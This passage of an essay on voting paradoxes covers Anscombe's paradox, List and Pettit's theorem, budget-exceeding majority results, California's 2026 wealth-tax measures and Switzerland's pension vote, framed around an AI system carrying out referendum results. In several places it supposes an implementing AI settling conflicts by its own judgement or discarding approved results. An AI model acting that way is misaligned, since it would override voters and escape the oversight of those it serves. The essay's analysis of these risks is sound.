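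Fritsch and Wattenhofer proved the slightly stronger result in *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) that some such combination always follows the majority on more than half of the questions. In their example with nine voters and seven questions, four voters say yes to everything, one says yes only to questions 1 to 3, two say yes only to questions 4 and 5, and two say yes only to questions 6 and 7. All seven proposals pass, but five of the nine voters disagree with most of the results. If officials reject the first two proposals and keep the other five, eight of the nine voters agree with most of the results.

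In other electorates, more majority decisions have to be overruled. Suppose 39 people vote on 20 proposals. Nineteen of them support all 20, and each of the other 20 supports a different single proposal. Every proposal passes by 20 to 19. But any combination that includes 12 or more of the proposals would lose a final vote by one vote, so getting a combination that passes means overruling at least nine of the 20 majorities. Few people would accept that as a minor correction to the public's decisions.

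Constantinescu and Wattenhofer found an efficient way to compute a combination that survives a final vote and follows the majority on more than half of the questions. Finding the surviving combination closest to the winning one is much harder. They proved that even checking whether the guarantee can be improved is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set of ballots. This matters less for short ballots, since a computer could check every combination of results on twenty questions.

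The choice is harder when several combinations are equally close. In the five-voter example, rejecting any one of the three proposals would leave four voters with two of the results they wanted and one voter with none. That voter would be voter 3 if the proposal in question 3 were rejected, and voter 1 if the proposal in question 1 were. The ballots provide no basis for preferring one of these combinations to another, so a system that chose among them would itself be deciding which voter gets none of the results they wanted.

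### When every voter prefers another combination

Voters may all prefer another combination to the winning one without their votes showing it. *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (Benoît and Kornhauser, 2009) illustrates this with elections for a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief, but the example works equally well with three proposals.

Suppose three villages of equal size share a council, and their residents vote separately on whether to close each village's school and use the savings to cut taxes. Everyone wants to keep their own village's school and close the other two. Two villages outvote the third on every question, so all three schools close. But everyone cares more about their own school than about the tax cut, so they would all rather have kept all three open.

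These preferences are separable, because the residents of each village want the other schools to close whatever happens to their own, so voting in sequence would not change the result if people voted sincerely. The totals also look reassuring, since two-thirds of voters support each closure and each voter is on the winning side twice.

Benoît and Kornhauser proved that this problem extends beyond simple majority rule. They call a voting rule efficient if it never selects an outcome when there is another that every voter prefers. If there are at least three questions and each is decided using only the votes on it, the only efficient rule is a dictatorship, in which the same person's answers always prevail. Requiring a two-thirds or three-quarters majority therefore cannot remove the problem altogether. As with the three bridges, the problem arises because the ballots do not show how voters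 rank the full combinations.

The theorem shows that such cases are possible, but it does not show that they are common. It has an exception for two yes-or-no questions decided by majority vote. With an odd number of voters, at least one person gets their favourite combination, so the voters cannot unanimously prefer another.

### The case for the winning combination

A winning combination that nobody chose may still be a fair compromise. People who disagree about three buildings cannot all have their first choice. In the town of 13, counting votes for whole combinations would produce a tie among YNN, NYN and NNY, with three supporters each. Brams and colleagues note that their paradox does not show that most voters would prefer one of the more popular combinations.

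The main argument for issue-by-issue majority is that it produces the fewest disagreements between voters and results, where each result that differs from a voter's answer counts as one disagreement. In the town of 13, building nothing produces 18 disagreements, six on each question. Building only the library produces 19, because seven people opposed it and six wanted each of the other two. Building any two produces 20, and building all three produces 21.

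This holds for any number of voters and questions. The total is the number of people on the losing side of each question, added up across all questions. Changing the result on one question affects only that question's part of the total. The majority result puts the smaller group on the losing side of each question, so no other combination can have a lower total.

Building nothing (NNN), which nobody chose, would also beat every other combination in a direct comparison if each resident prefers the combination that matches more of their answers and is indifferent when the numbers are equal. NNN beats YNN by 7 to 6, YYN by 3 to 2 with eight residents indifferent, and YYY by 9 to 4. The other combinations with one Y lose by the same margin as YNN, and the others with two Ys lose by the same margin as YYN.

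The winning combination can lose to another combination, but when preferences are separable, any combination that beats it also loses to some other. In the five-voter example, NNN beats YYY by 3 to 2, YYN beats NNN by 2 to 1 with two voters indifferent, and YYY beats YYN by 3 to 2. If officials replaced YYY with NNN because more voters preferred it, the same reasoning would have them replace NNN with YYN, and then YYN with YYY.

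The 1993 votes in Congress also look better by this standard. Only 18 percent of House members voted for both the budget and the trade agreement, but only 14 percent lost on both votes. The most popular combination, the trade agreement without the budget, would have disappointed 32 percent on both. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, reach a similar conclusion about bundling in general. They argue that groups combine issues to save time and effort, but that deciding each issue separately would maximise value for the group if time and energy were unlimited.

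This defence changes the meaning of premise 2. The defence supports treating the winning combination as an acceptable settlement, but not as a description of what a majority has in mind. The difference would matter to a system using the list as a specification. In the town of 13, NNN is a reason not to build the three proposed buildings, but it is weak evidence that residents would oppose a fourth.

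The defence also requires, among other things, that people's preferences on one question don't depend on the results of the others, which is doubtful for taxes and spending.

The second condition is that the stakes are equal. Brams and colleagues show that issue-by-issue majority voting is equivalent to scoring whole combinations. With three questions, a YYY ballot gives 3 points to YYY, 1 point to each combination that differs on one question, −1 to each that differs on two, and −3 to NNN. The combination with the most points wins. These scores assume that every mismatch matters equally to a voter, so they cannot represent someone who cares about the library and hardly notices the rink. The school closures do not meet this condition, because closing all three schools produces the fewest disagreements, but each resident cares more about the one result they opposed than about both results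 they wanted.

If everyone agrees on how important each question is, for example that one is twice as important as another, majority voting still minimises total disagreement, weighted by importance. Baharav and colleagues found that, with shared weights, some combination that survives a final vote still agrees with the majority results on more than half of the total weight. If voters hold even two different sets of weights, this guarantee disappears, and every surviving combination may be very far from the winning combination. They cite a 2023 Pew Research study that found large differences between American parties over which issues matter.

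Even with separable preferences and equal stakes, the combination that produces the fewest total disagreements can distribute them very unevenly. If 51 people give the same answers to 20 questions and 49 people give the opposite answers, the 49 lose on all 20. No other combination produces fewer disagreements, and because a majority chose the whole winning list, neither the paradox of multiple elections nor Anscombe's paradox occurs.

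## Majorities that contradict one another

Premise 3 concerns whether a government can carry out all the results together. The results are consistent if logic, law and the facts allow it to. This is often possible even when few people like the combination. The town of 13, for example, could easily build nothing.

People call vote results contradictory in quite different situations. Some results contradict each other logically, so no government could carry them all out, whatever its laws. This happens if a city votes both to sell its only bus depot and to keep it. Other results contradict each other only given some further fact. For example, votes for a new school and a new clinic contradict each other if the city has only one site, with room for one building.

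Two policies are legally incompatible when a government could physically carry out both but the law forbids the combination. Suppose voters approve an ordinary law that taxes yachts and a constitutional amendment that bans taxes on boats. Officials could send out the yacht tax bills, but a court would stop them because the constitution outranks ordinary laws. Voters could remove this conflict, unlike a physical one, by later changing the constitution.

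Other policies work against each other without being contradictory. A city could cut both bus fares and parking charges, even though cheaper parking encourages the driving that cheaper fares discourage. Doing both would waste some money, but voters might want to help both bus passengers and shopkeepers. An implementing system that treated these results as a contradiction would have an excuse to discard one that voters had approved.

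### One hundred consistent voters

In a hypothetical country, 100 voters decide separately whether to raise pensions, raise taxes and ban new government borrowing. The government has no savings and nothing it can cut, so it must pay for higher pensions with either higher taxes or new loans. If answers are listed in the order pensions, taxes, borrowing ban, the only inconsistent ballot is yes, no, yes, which combines higher pensions with no tax rise and no borrowing. The voters cast these ballots, listed in the same order.

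| Ballot | What these people want | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| YYY | Higher pensions, paid for with taxes | 36 |
| NNY | No extra spending, taxes or debt | 34 |
| YNN | Higher pensions, paid for with loans | 30 |

The pension rise passes with 66 votes, the tax rise fails with 64 against, and the borrowing ban passes with 70. The winning combination, YNY, is the only one of the eight that the government cannot carry out, and nobody voted for it, since every voter had a workable plan.

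The government could have followed any two of the three results. It could have raised pensions by borrowing alone or by raising taxes alone, or it could have done neither and left pensions unchanged.

The same contradictory result, YNY, wins whenever an electorate consists of these three groups and none has a majority. Pensions fail only if more than half the voters are in the NNY group, the tax rise passes only if more than half are in the YYY group, and the borrowing ban fails only if more than half are in the YNN group. All three groups hold ordinary political positions, so a country could easily divide this way.

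Vote totals do not show which answers came from the same person. An official who saw only the totals might conclude that the public wants higher pensions without paying for them, even though no voter had asked for that.

Large majorities can rule out a contradiction. A consistent voter must disagree with at least one of the three results YNY, so 100 consistent voters can cast at most 200 votes for the winning sides. In the example, the winning sides received 66, 64 and 70 votes, which add up to exactly 200. If every ballot was consistent and the winning sides averaged more than two-thirds of the voters, these three results could not occur together. For a contradiction that needs four results, the threshold is an average of three-quarters, and for one that needs ten, it is nine-tenths.

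Requiring a two-thirds majority to pass a proposal does not give the same protection, because a proposal can still fail when far fewer than two-thirds of voters oppose it. Suppose the groups had 40, 30 and 30 members instead. The pension rise and the borrowing ban would each pass with 70 votes and the tax rise would fail with only 40, so the government would face the same contradiction.

### List and Pettit's theorem

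In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that a whole class of voting rules shares this weakness. Grandi credits them with the first mathematical treatment of such problems, which opened a research area called judgment aggregation. Their theorem applies when two or more people judge at least two separate statements and also the claim that both are true. No rule for combining their judgements can satisfy all of these conditions:

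- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible set of ballots, provided that each voter answers every question and is consistent.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots.
- Systematicity: the result on each question depends only on the answers to that question, and in the same way for every question and for either answer.
- Collective rationality: the results answer every question, are consistent, and include whatever follows logically from them.

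Issue-by-issue majority with an odd number of voters satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity, so it must sometimes violate collective rationality.

The pension example has a slightly different logical form, but the same conditions conflict there too, which three voters are enough to prove. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of people on each side matters. When the voters split two to one, the result must therefore always match the view of the two or always match the view of the one.

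Suppose the rule picks the answer given by two of the three voters, and the ballots are YYY, NNY and YNN. Two voters want higher pensions, two oppose the tax rise and two want the borrowing ban, so the result is YNY. The proof also has to cover a rule that picks the answer given by only one voter, although nobody would propose it. If the ballots are then YYN, NYY and NNN, one voter wants higher pensions, one opposes the tax rise and one wants the borrowing ban, so the result is again YNY.

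A government could avoid the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. Giving up universal domain means relying on certain patterns of opinion not to occur, which may be reasonable if opinion follows a single political scale. Suppose an odd number of voters could stand in a line so that, on every question, all the yes voters were at one end and all the no voters were at the other. The person in the middle would be on the winning side every time, so the winning combination would be that person's ballot, which is consistent. But voters' opinions have to fall into this pattern by themselves, because a government could enforce it only by refusing some people's consistent ballots.

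Without anonymity, some people's ballots would count for more than others'. In the extreme case, one person's ballot would decide everything, so the results would always be consistent but there would no longer be a collective vote. An AI carrying out the results would have some of that person's power if it settled every conflict by its own judgement.

If the government gave up systematicity, the answer to one question could affect the result on another. It might hold binding votes on pensions and borrowing and then set taxes at whatever level those results required. In the example, taxes would rise although 64 of the 100 voters had said no. Many reconciliation rules, which turn inconsistent results into consistent ones, give up this condition. It is probably the easiest condition to give up, but without it the vote on a question no longer settles that question.

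One way to relax collective rationality is to leave some questions undecided. If an answer needed more than two-thirds of the votes to win, the 100 voters would have settled only the borrowing ban, leaving pensions (66 in favour) and taxes (64 against) open. However, the government has to pay pensioners some amount next month, and keeping the present amount would in effect answer no on pensions. The government could instead accept the inconsistent results, but somebody would then have to choose which result to disregard.

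### Why two results are safer than three

Grandi proved that consistent ballots always produce consistent majority results if the requirements connecting the questions can be written as conditions that each involve at most two questions. Otherwise, some set of consistent ballots will produce an inconsistent result.

Suppose a site has room for a school or a clinic but not both, and everyone votes on both proposals. If both pass, more than half the voters supported each one, so at least one person must have supported both and cast an inconsistent ballot. If people can skip questions, both proposals could pass without any inconsistent ballots, because a few people could pass the school and a few others the clinic if most voters left those questions blank.

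The pension requirement links three questions. It can be met by leaving pensions alone, raising taxes or allowing loans, and no condition on just two of the questions is equivalent to it. This difference affects how a government can respond. If the school and the clinic both pass, officials might prevent a repeat by explaining on the ballot that the site has room for only one. Explaining the budget to the 100 voters would change nothing, because each of them has already taken it into account.

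Grandi describes a similar problem in a court of three judges. The court must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is liable. Liability requires both a valid contract and a breach. One judge answers yes to all three questions, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds a valid contract but no breach. The court therefore finds, by 2 to 1 each time, that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it and that the defendant is not liable. A public vote could produce the same contradiction if it asked whether a dam was unsafe, whether the state should remove unsafe dams and whether it should remove this one.

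Votes on priorities have the same weakness. Suppose three voters rank health, schools and roads for extra money. The first ranks them health, schools, roads; the second roads, health, schools; and the third schools, roads, health. Majorities prefer health to schools, schools to roads, and roads to health. Whichever one the implementing system funded, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. Grandi shows that it fits the same definition as the court's problem, since every ballot is consistent but the majority result is not.

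### California's tax measures of November 2026

California's ballot of 3 November 2026 is a real test, because some of its measures were written to defeat another. According to CalMatters' *California voters will decide 14 ballot measures, billionaire tax included*, a health care workers' union sponsored Proposition 40, a 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth. Google co-founder Sergey Brin and other opponents sponsored Propositions 41 and 42, countermeasures meant to cancel or weaken Proposition 40 if it also passes. The California Teachers Association sponsored Proposition 3, a separate tax on high incomes.

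The secretary of state has until 11 December to certify the results (CalMatters, *Live California election results*, 2026), so the available figures come from the Associated Press. *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026) gives them for Proposition 40, and *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (Political Wire, 2026) gives them for Proposition 42, with an estimated 96 percent of votes counted. *California voters reject Proposition 41, AP reports* (KGTV, 2026) is the source for the defeat of Proposition 41, and *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026) is the source for the approval of the high-income tax.

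| Proposition | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Make permanent a temporary surtax on high incomes that began in 2012 | Approved |
| 40 | Tax billionaires once, at 5% of their net worth | Rejected, 52.8% to 47.2% |
| 41 | Require audits of programmes funded by new special taxes, and stop new state taxes from escaping the state spending limit | Rejected |
| 42 | Ban new taxes on owning personal assets, and most retroactive taxes | Approved, by about 2.6 percentage points |

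The union estimated that Proposition 40 would raise $100 billion, mainly for health care and education. Its tax applied to billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote. Proposition 42 therefore conflicted with Proposition 40 in two ways, by banning both taxes on wealth and retroactive taxes.

According to the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, Propositions 40, 41 and 42 each contained a clause about conflicts with other measures. Proposition 40's clause covered any other measure on the ballot that taxed billionaires' net worth ("not income"), affected the rate of such a tax or directed how to spend the money. Proposition 41's covered any initiative that set different audit rules for special taxes or exempted a state tax from the spending limit. Proposition 42's covered any other initiative that taxed the ownership of personal assets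 or imposed tax on the basis of past conduct or status.

Under all three clauses, the measure with more yes votes would have prevailed. Proposition 40 would then have cancelled only the conflicting provisions of a rival, whereas Propositions 41 and 42, the two countermeasures, would have cancelled the entire rival measure. If a rival had won more votes than a countermeasure and a court had later struck the rival down, the countermeasure would have taken effect.

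These clauses and the substance of the measures show which pairs could have conflicted.

| If both passed | Would they conflict? |
|---|---|
| 40 and 42 | Yes, in law: 42 bans the tax that 40 imposes |
| 40 and 41 | Yes, in law, if 40 set different audit rules or exempted its tax from the spending limit |
| 3 and 41 | Possibly, if 3 exempted its tax from the spending limit |
| 3 and 40 | No: one taxes income and the other taxes wealth |
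| 3 and 42 | No: a ban on taxing what people own leaves the state free to tax what they earn |
| 41 and 42 | No: the state can audit some taxes and ban others |

The actual results are consistent, because California can keep collecting the surtax on high incomes while it collects no tax on wealth. But if slightly more than 2.8 percent of voters had switched to yes on Proposition 40 without changing their answer on Proposition 42, both would have passed and they would have conflicted legally. Assuming that similar numbers of people answered each question, Proposition 42 would have had more yes votes and so would have cancelled a tax that a majority had just approved.

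By itself, the defeat of Proposition 40 would have left the status quo in place, but Proposition 42 changed the state constitution. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) points out that many Democratic leaders had said they wanted the wealthy to pay more but disliked how Proposition 40 was written. They can no longer consider a better-written tax on assets unless voters change the constitution again. The union has promised to try again in 2028.

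### Are the voters or the observers confused?

Hwang and colleagues describe the results as "mixed signals" from voters who want to tax the rich only sometimes. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, argues instead that Californians have long used the ballot to reject or limit taxes, and that the results on Propositions 40 and 42 continued this pattern. The approval of Proposition 3 fits this account less well, although voters may not have seen an existing surtax as a tax increase.

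Earlier votes support that possibility. Californians approved the surtax in 2012 and extended it in 2016 with 63 percent in favour. In 2022, 58 percent rejected an additional tax on incomes above $2 million. A voter who wanted to keep California's existing taxes and add no new ones could have voted with the majority in 2016, in 2022 and on Propositions 3, 40 and 42 in 2026.

Voters also had other reasons to distinguish between the two taxes. An income tax applies to money people receive, whereas Proposition 40 required billionaires to value assets they had not sold, such as private companies and art. The income surtax would be collected every year and the wealth tax only once, and Governor Gavin Newsom and others argued that a one-time tax would not solve the state's financial problems. Someone could also support wealth taxes in general but object to one that depended on where people had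 lived ten months earlier. The slogan "tax the rich" covers all these proposals, but it was not itself a question on the ballot.

These distinctions can be used to defend the results, but that doesn't show how many voters made them. If blank answers are ignored, the two published figures imply that between 4 and about 51 percent of voters said no to Proposition 40 and yes to Proposition 42. They also imply that at least 1.5 percent said no to both, as a supporter of a different wealth tax might have done.

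Some people may have voted yes on Proposition 42 only to protect their pensions. Yu and colleagues report that its supporters advertised it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts, in a campaign that billionaires funded with $159 million. But Proposition 40 already exempted ordinary pensions and most retirement accounts. A voter who wanted to tax billionaires and protect pensions could have voted yes on both without realising that one might cancel the other.

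The same defence applies to people who vote for higher pensions, no tax rise and no borrowing. They may expect the government to cut something else or to collect more revenue as the economy grows. Their votes are inconsistent only if neither is possible, which critics often assume. An AI system carrying out the results could make the same mistake. If it had to publish the law or fact that it believed made the results incompatible, citizens could at least dispute it.

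However, defending the voters does not rescue premise 3, because the 100 voters needed no defence and their results still conflicted.

### How often approved measures clash

To estimate how often approved measures conflict legally, we would need to know how many measures voters approved and how many of those a court or official then found incompatible with another. The evidence gathered here consists of examples and partial totals, which do not give a rate for California or the United States. American voters considered 146 statewide measures in the 2026 midterm cycle, according to *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (Treisman, 2026). That total includes measures that failed, and measures in different states cannot conflict in the way that Propositions 40 and 42 could. California's 14 measures form 91 pairs, but the measures in most of those pairs are unrelated.

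CalMatters describes two earlier contests between rival measures in California. In 1978, voters approved Proposition 13, which limited property taxes, and rejected the legislature's milder alternative, Proposition 8. In 2022, casino-owning tribes and online betting companies sponsored competing measures on sports betting, and voters rejected both. Voters did not approve both rivals in either contest, or in the one between Propositions 40 and 42. Given Grandi's result, we would expect this if most people avoid voting for both sides of an obvious conflict. But three famous cases are a poor basis for an estimate, and voters may miss less obvious conflicts more easily.

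Negotiation also removes conflicts before anyone votes. In 2026, last-minute compromises settled three disputes between sponsors of rival measures in California. One dispute was between personal injury lawyers and ride-hailing companies, another was between hospital executives and a health care union, and the third concerned the vote needed to pass local taxes. The ballot had 14 measures but could have had as many as 20. Ballotpedia's *Two California tax initiatives targeting personal asset taxes and special tax rules* reports that sponsors had withdrawn 14 initiatives since the state began to allow this in 2014, though not necessarily because of a conflict. Counting only clashes between approved measures would therefore understate how often proposals conflict. An AI-run government that put every proposal to a vote without giving sponsors time to negotiate could expect more clashes than California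 has.

The rules also affect how many conflicts people create on purpose. Opponents of a proposal have more reason to write a countermeasure if an AI will act on the results automatically. Researchers could not measure that effect from the history of ordinary referendums. Court records would also leave out contradictions like the one among the 100 voters, where no measure forbids another and the conflict appears only when the government tries to balance its budget.

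## Spending that voters approve and taxes that they refuse

A government can approve two projects that are compatible in law and in practice and still not have the money for both. Premise 4 says that the results can be paid for, which means that they must satisfy the budget constraint. Let x(j) be 1 if project j passes and 0 if it fails, and let c(j) be its yearly cost. With m projects on the ballot, the constraint is

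c(1)x(1) + c(2)x(2) + … + c(m)x(m) ≤ R + D

R is the revenue left after existing commitments, and D is the borrowing that the law permits. If voters also decide on taxes, R depends on which tax changes they approve. *A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods* (2018) states a simpler version for cities that let residents choose projects, in which R + D is fixed and the total cost of the winning projects must not exceed it.

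### Affordable ballots with an unaffordable result

Suppose a town has 100 to spend, in whatever unit, and three voters decide on three projects that cost 50 each.

| | Project a | Project b | Project c | Cost of the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 100 |
| Voter 2 | No | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| Voter 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 100 |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | 150 |

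Separate votes on spending measures can produce a combination that exceeds the budget by half, even when every voter stayed within it. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) uses an example of this kind to show why a majority vote on each measure may not produce a usable budget. Grandi connects it to the paradox of multiple elections, in which three proposals can pass even though no voter supported all three. If the budget covered any two of those proposals but not all three, the winning proposals would exceed it.

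If every ballot is affordable, the overspending is limited. With n voters and a budget of B, all the ballots together approve spending of at most n × B. Each winning project appears on more than half of the ballots, so the winning projects cost less than 2B in total. Larger majorities lower the limit. If every winning project has at least two-thirds support, the total cannot exceed 1.5B, which is what the three voters spent. With three-quarters support, it cannot exceed about 1.33B. To rule out overspending by raising the required majority, a town would have to require unanimity.

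This modest guarantee holds only if each voter's own choices fit within the budget. Ordinary ballots don't require this or show a running total of the spending.

The town could drop one project, but the ballots provide no basis for choosing which one, as in the five-voter example of Anscombe's paradox.

### Switzerland's thirteenth pension payment

Swiss voters recently approved a large expense, an extra monthly payment each year from the state old-age pension system (AHV in German). They then rejected the tax that parliament had chosen to help pay for it.

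| Date | Proposal | Yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2024 | Pay a thirteenth monthly pension each year | 58.3% | Approved |
| 3 March 2024 | Raise the retirement age | 25.2% | Rejected |
| 29 November 2026 | Raise value-added tax (VAT) to help fund the payment | 44.8% | Rejected |

The 2024 figures come from the Federal Statistical Office's *Year 2024*, which puts turnout at about 58 percent for both questions. On the same day, a large majority of voters voted for higher pensions and an even larger majority rejected one obvious way to reduce the cost of pensions.

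In admin.ch's *Initiative for a 13th OASI pension payment*, an official summary of the proposal, the government warned voters that the payment would probably cost about 4.1 billion francs a year and that the pension system would need more income or have to cut benefits. The summary also notes that the initiative "leaves the question of funding open" and that deficits were likely after 2030 even without the extra payment. But the trade unions and Social Democrats who launched the initiative said at the time that the system could afford it without extra funding, according to Journal21's *Bundesrat und Parlament* (2026). Someone who voted yes might have accepted a later tax rise or believed that none would be needed.

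Parliament took a long time to choose a tax. The lower house originally wanted a temporary VAT increase, while the upper house also wanted to raise payroll contributions. Le News' *Swiss parliament leaves extra state pension only partly funded* (2026) reports that the lower house narrowly rejected the payroll increase in June 2026. The VAT increase passed by 108 to 85 in the lower house and 28 to 13 in the upper house, according to Swissinfo's *VAT to be increased to fund 13th Swiss pension payment*. The standard rate would rise from 8.1 to 8.5 percent in 2028, and the reduced rate on food and medicines would stay the same. The increase required a change to the constitution, so it needed a majority of voters and a majority of cantons.

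The Swiss pension tax rise failed to win a majority of either voters or cantons. Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export rules* (2026) reports that 55.2 percent voted no. Only two of the 26 cantons, Basel-Stadt and Neuchâtel, voted yes, according to Moneycab's *AHV-Zusatzfinanzierung wird von Volk und Ständen verworfen* (2026).

The tax would have covered only about a third of the payment's cost, raising 1.4 billion francs a year according to Le News. The federal government already pays 20.2 percent, so the two sources together would have covered just over half. Funding everything beyond the federal share through VAT would have required an increase of about one percentage point instead of 0.4. Even if voters had approved the tax, the payments in 2026 and 2027 would have had no dedicated funding, leaving a gap of about 9 billion francs.

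About 2.6 million pensioners are still due to receive their first extra payment in December 2026. Blick's *Baume-Schneider s'exprime sur le financement de l'AVS* (2026) reports that the minister responsible, Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, stressed afterwards that the vote had concerned only the funding. She expected a pension shortfall of about 4 billion francs a year. Moneycab reports that the pension fund will now shrink faster, and Swissinfo expects the annual cost to rise from 4.2 billion francs to 5.4 billion by 2040.

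### Can Switzerland carry out all three results?

For now, the government can make the payment, leave the retirement age alone and keep VAT at 8.1 percent by drawing on the pension fund. It will be unable to do all three only if the fund runs too low and no other money has replaced it. Whether a set of vote results is affordable therefore depends on how far ahead someone looks, and an AI system that checked only next year's accounts would find no problem.

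Running down the fund is also a policy, and nobody voted for it. A smaller fund earns less from its investments, so delay makes the eventual solution more expensive. An AI that treated the three results as its complete instructions would run down the fund by default.

The votes leave other sources of funding open, including payroll contributions and cuts to other spending. Journal21 reports that opponents of the VAT increase disputed only how to fund the pension, not the pension itself. The right-wing Swiss People's Party would have preferred savings elsewhere. The liberal FDP argued that the tax would reduce people's purchasing power and burden small businesses. It called for structural changes to the pension system, possibly including a higher retirement age. Voters had rejected a higher retirement age by three to one in 2024, but Baume-Schneider said before the November vote that a no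 would bring it back into discussion.

The totals don't show that many individuals wanted the payment without having to fund it. If the same people had voted both times, at least 13.5 percent of them must have approved the payment and refused the tax. But the 41.7 percent who had opposed the payment could have supplied three-quarters of the votes against the tax. Most people may have had a workable plan, as with the 100 voters who disagreed about pensions, taxes and borrowing. The electorate also changed in the 32 months between the votes, as did prices and the public finances.

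Finding a plan that a majority supports is harder. Studer (2026) reports in *AHV-Reform verzögert sich wegen Mehrwertsteuerabstimmung* that the government will not present its next pension reform until 2027. In *So verfahren ist die Lage nach dem AHV-Steuerdebakel*, Blunschi (2026) doubts that many of the proposals for lasting funding could win a majority. If voters reject each possible source of money in a separate vote, the government will have an expense that it has no permitted way to fund.

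### What people choose when they can see the bill

Polls often show a similar pattern. In a March 2023 survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 60 percent of American adults thought the federal government spent too much. But 65 percent thought it spent too little on education, 63 percent too little on health care and 62 percent too little on Social Security, the public pension programme. In a Gallup poll the following month, 60 percent thought their federal income tax was too high.

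At least a quarter of the people in the first survey must have thought both that total spending was too high and that education spending was too low. These views are consistent if a person wants to cut something else. They are harder to defend if that person also wants more money for health care and pensions, because those programmes, together with defence and interest on the debt, make up most of federal spending. In a series of yes-or-no votes, people could express all these wishes without having to say where the money should come from.

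People can give different answers when they have to decide on taxes and spending together rather than separately. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested this in *How the American Public Would Deal with the Budget Deficit* (2011). Respondents saw a projected federal budget divided into 31 spending areas, along with possible tax changes, and could adjust each item while watching the effect on the deficit. On average they cut spending by $146 billion and raised tax revenue by about twice as much, roughly $290 billion, although the public usually tells pollsters that taxes are too high.

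The exercise was hypothetical, so nobody had to pay the taxes they chose. The researchers also selected the spending areas and tax options, which gave them some influence over the result. The exercise is still good evidence that people demand more services and lower taxes partly because of how pollsters ask the questions.

Other researchers have built the trade-off into the survey itself. Adam Bonica did so in *Measuring Public Spending Preferences Using an Interactive Budgeting Tool* (2015). In *Measuring Attitudes toward Public Spending Using a Multivariate Tax Summary Experiment* (2022), Lucy Barnes, Jack Blumenau and Benjamin Lauderdale asked people in Britain about packages of spending and tax changes that left the deficit unchanged. Support for a package that raises spending is more informative than support for higher spending alone, because respondents also accept the tax rises or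 cuts elsewhere that would fund it.

If every voter submits a budget that adds up to 100, the average of those budgets also adds up to 100, whereas majority votes on each item can produce a different total. In the town with three projects, each project received 50 from two of the three voters, so each project's average is 33.3 and the total is 100. The majority result came to 150 because it raised each of those averages to the full 50. Averaging works for departments that can use any amount of money, but not for projects such as a bridge, which need full funding to be built.

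### Budgets that voters have partly written

California is the usual example of what happens when voters control spending and taxes separately. Proposition 13 of 1978 limited property taxes and required a two-thirds vote of the legislature to raise state taxes. In 1988 voters approved Proposition 98, which guarantees schools and community colleges minimum state funding. Critics blamed measures like these for the state's repeated budget crises, arguing that voters had required so much spending and restricted taxes so tightly that legislators could no longer adjust either.

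Matsusaka tested this claim in *Direct Democracy and Fiscal Gridlock* (2005). He added up the spending that voter-approved initiatives required in the 2003–04 budget and found that it made up at most 32 percent of the total. Most of this was the school funding guarantee, and the legislature would probably have spent much of that money on schools anyway. He also found that initiatives had left legislators with substantial ways to raise revenue.

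This is strong evidence that voters had not taken over California's budget, but weaker evidence on whether they had made it harder to balance. Federal rules, court orders and debt payments also commit money, so a third of the budget may be a large share of what legislators could otherwise change. The two-thirds requirement for taxes can also block an increase that most legislators support, even though it doesn't forbid any particular tax.

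Matsusaka's figure is also less reassuring for an AI-run government than for California. The state coped with its initiatives partly because elected officials could still adjust the other two-thirds of the budget. They could also suspend the school guarantee for a year by a two-thirds vote. If citizens voted on every major item and the implementing system had to follow every result, no part of the budget would be left to adjust after a mistake or a fall in revenue.

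Colorado came closer to a direct conflict. In 1992 its voters approved the Taxpayer's Bill of Rights, a constitutional amendment that requires a popular vote on tax increases and limits the growth of state revenue to inflation plus population growth. The state must refund anything above the limit unless voters let it keep the money. In 2000 voters approved Amendment 23, which required base school funding per pupil to grow each year by inflation plus one percentage point for ten years, and by inflation after that.

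The state could comply with both amendments while the economy grew. Amendment 23 set aside some income tax revenue for schools and exempted it from the limit. But when a recession reduced revenue soon afterwards, the increases in school funding continued and the revenue limit began to rise from a lower level, which left less money for the rest of the budget. In 2005 voters approved Referendum C, a proposal from the legislature that let the state keep revenue above the limit for five years and prevented recessions from permanently lowering the limit.

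Amendment 23 protected "base" funding, so after the financial crisis of 2008 legislators cut the additional money that districts received for higher living costs, small size and similar factors. At its peak the reduction was about $1 billion a year. Parents and school districts sued, arguing that voters had wanted total funding to rise. In *Dwyer v. State* (2015) the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 for the legislature, and the reduction lasted until the 2024–25 budget.

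Colorado's voters had approved two rules, eight years apart, that were easy to reconcile in good years but very hard to reconcile in bad ones. No check at the time of the second vote could have settled whether the state could keep affording both, because that depended on when recessions would come, which nobody could predict. The state avoided a breakdown because it held another referendum, the legislature looked for flexibility in the text, and a court accepted the legislature's reading. An AI system carrying out such votes would need some equivalent of all three, or instructions that already covered a fall in revenue.

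### Ballots that include the budget

Cities have tried a more direct solution in participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. Some ballots let residents tick the projects they like. In knapsack voting, each resident instead chooses a set of projects whose total cost fits within the available money.

Limiting each ballot to the budget isn't enough to keep total spending within it. The three voters with 100 to spend all submitted valid knapsack ballots, and their majorities still approved projects costing 150. The counting rule also has to stop approving projects when the money runs out.

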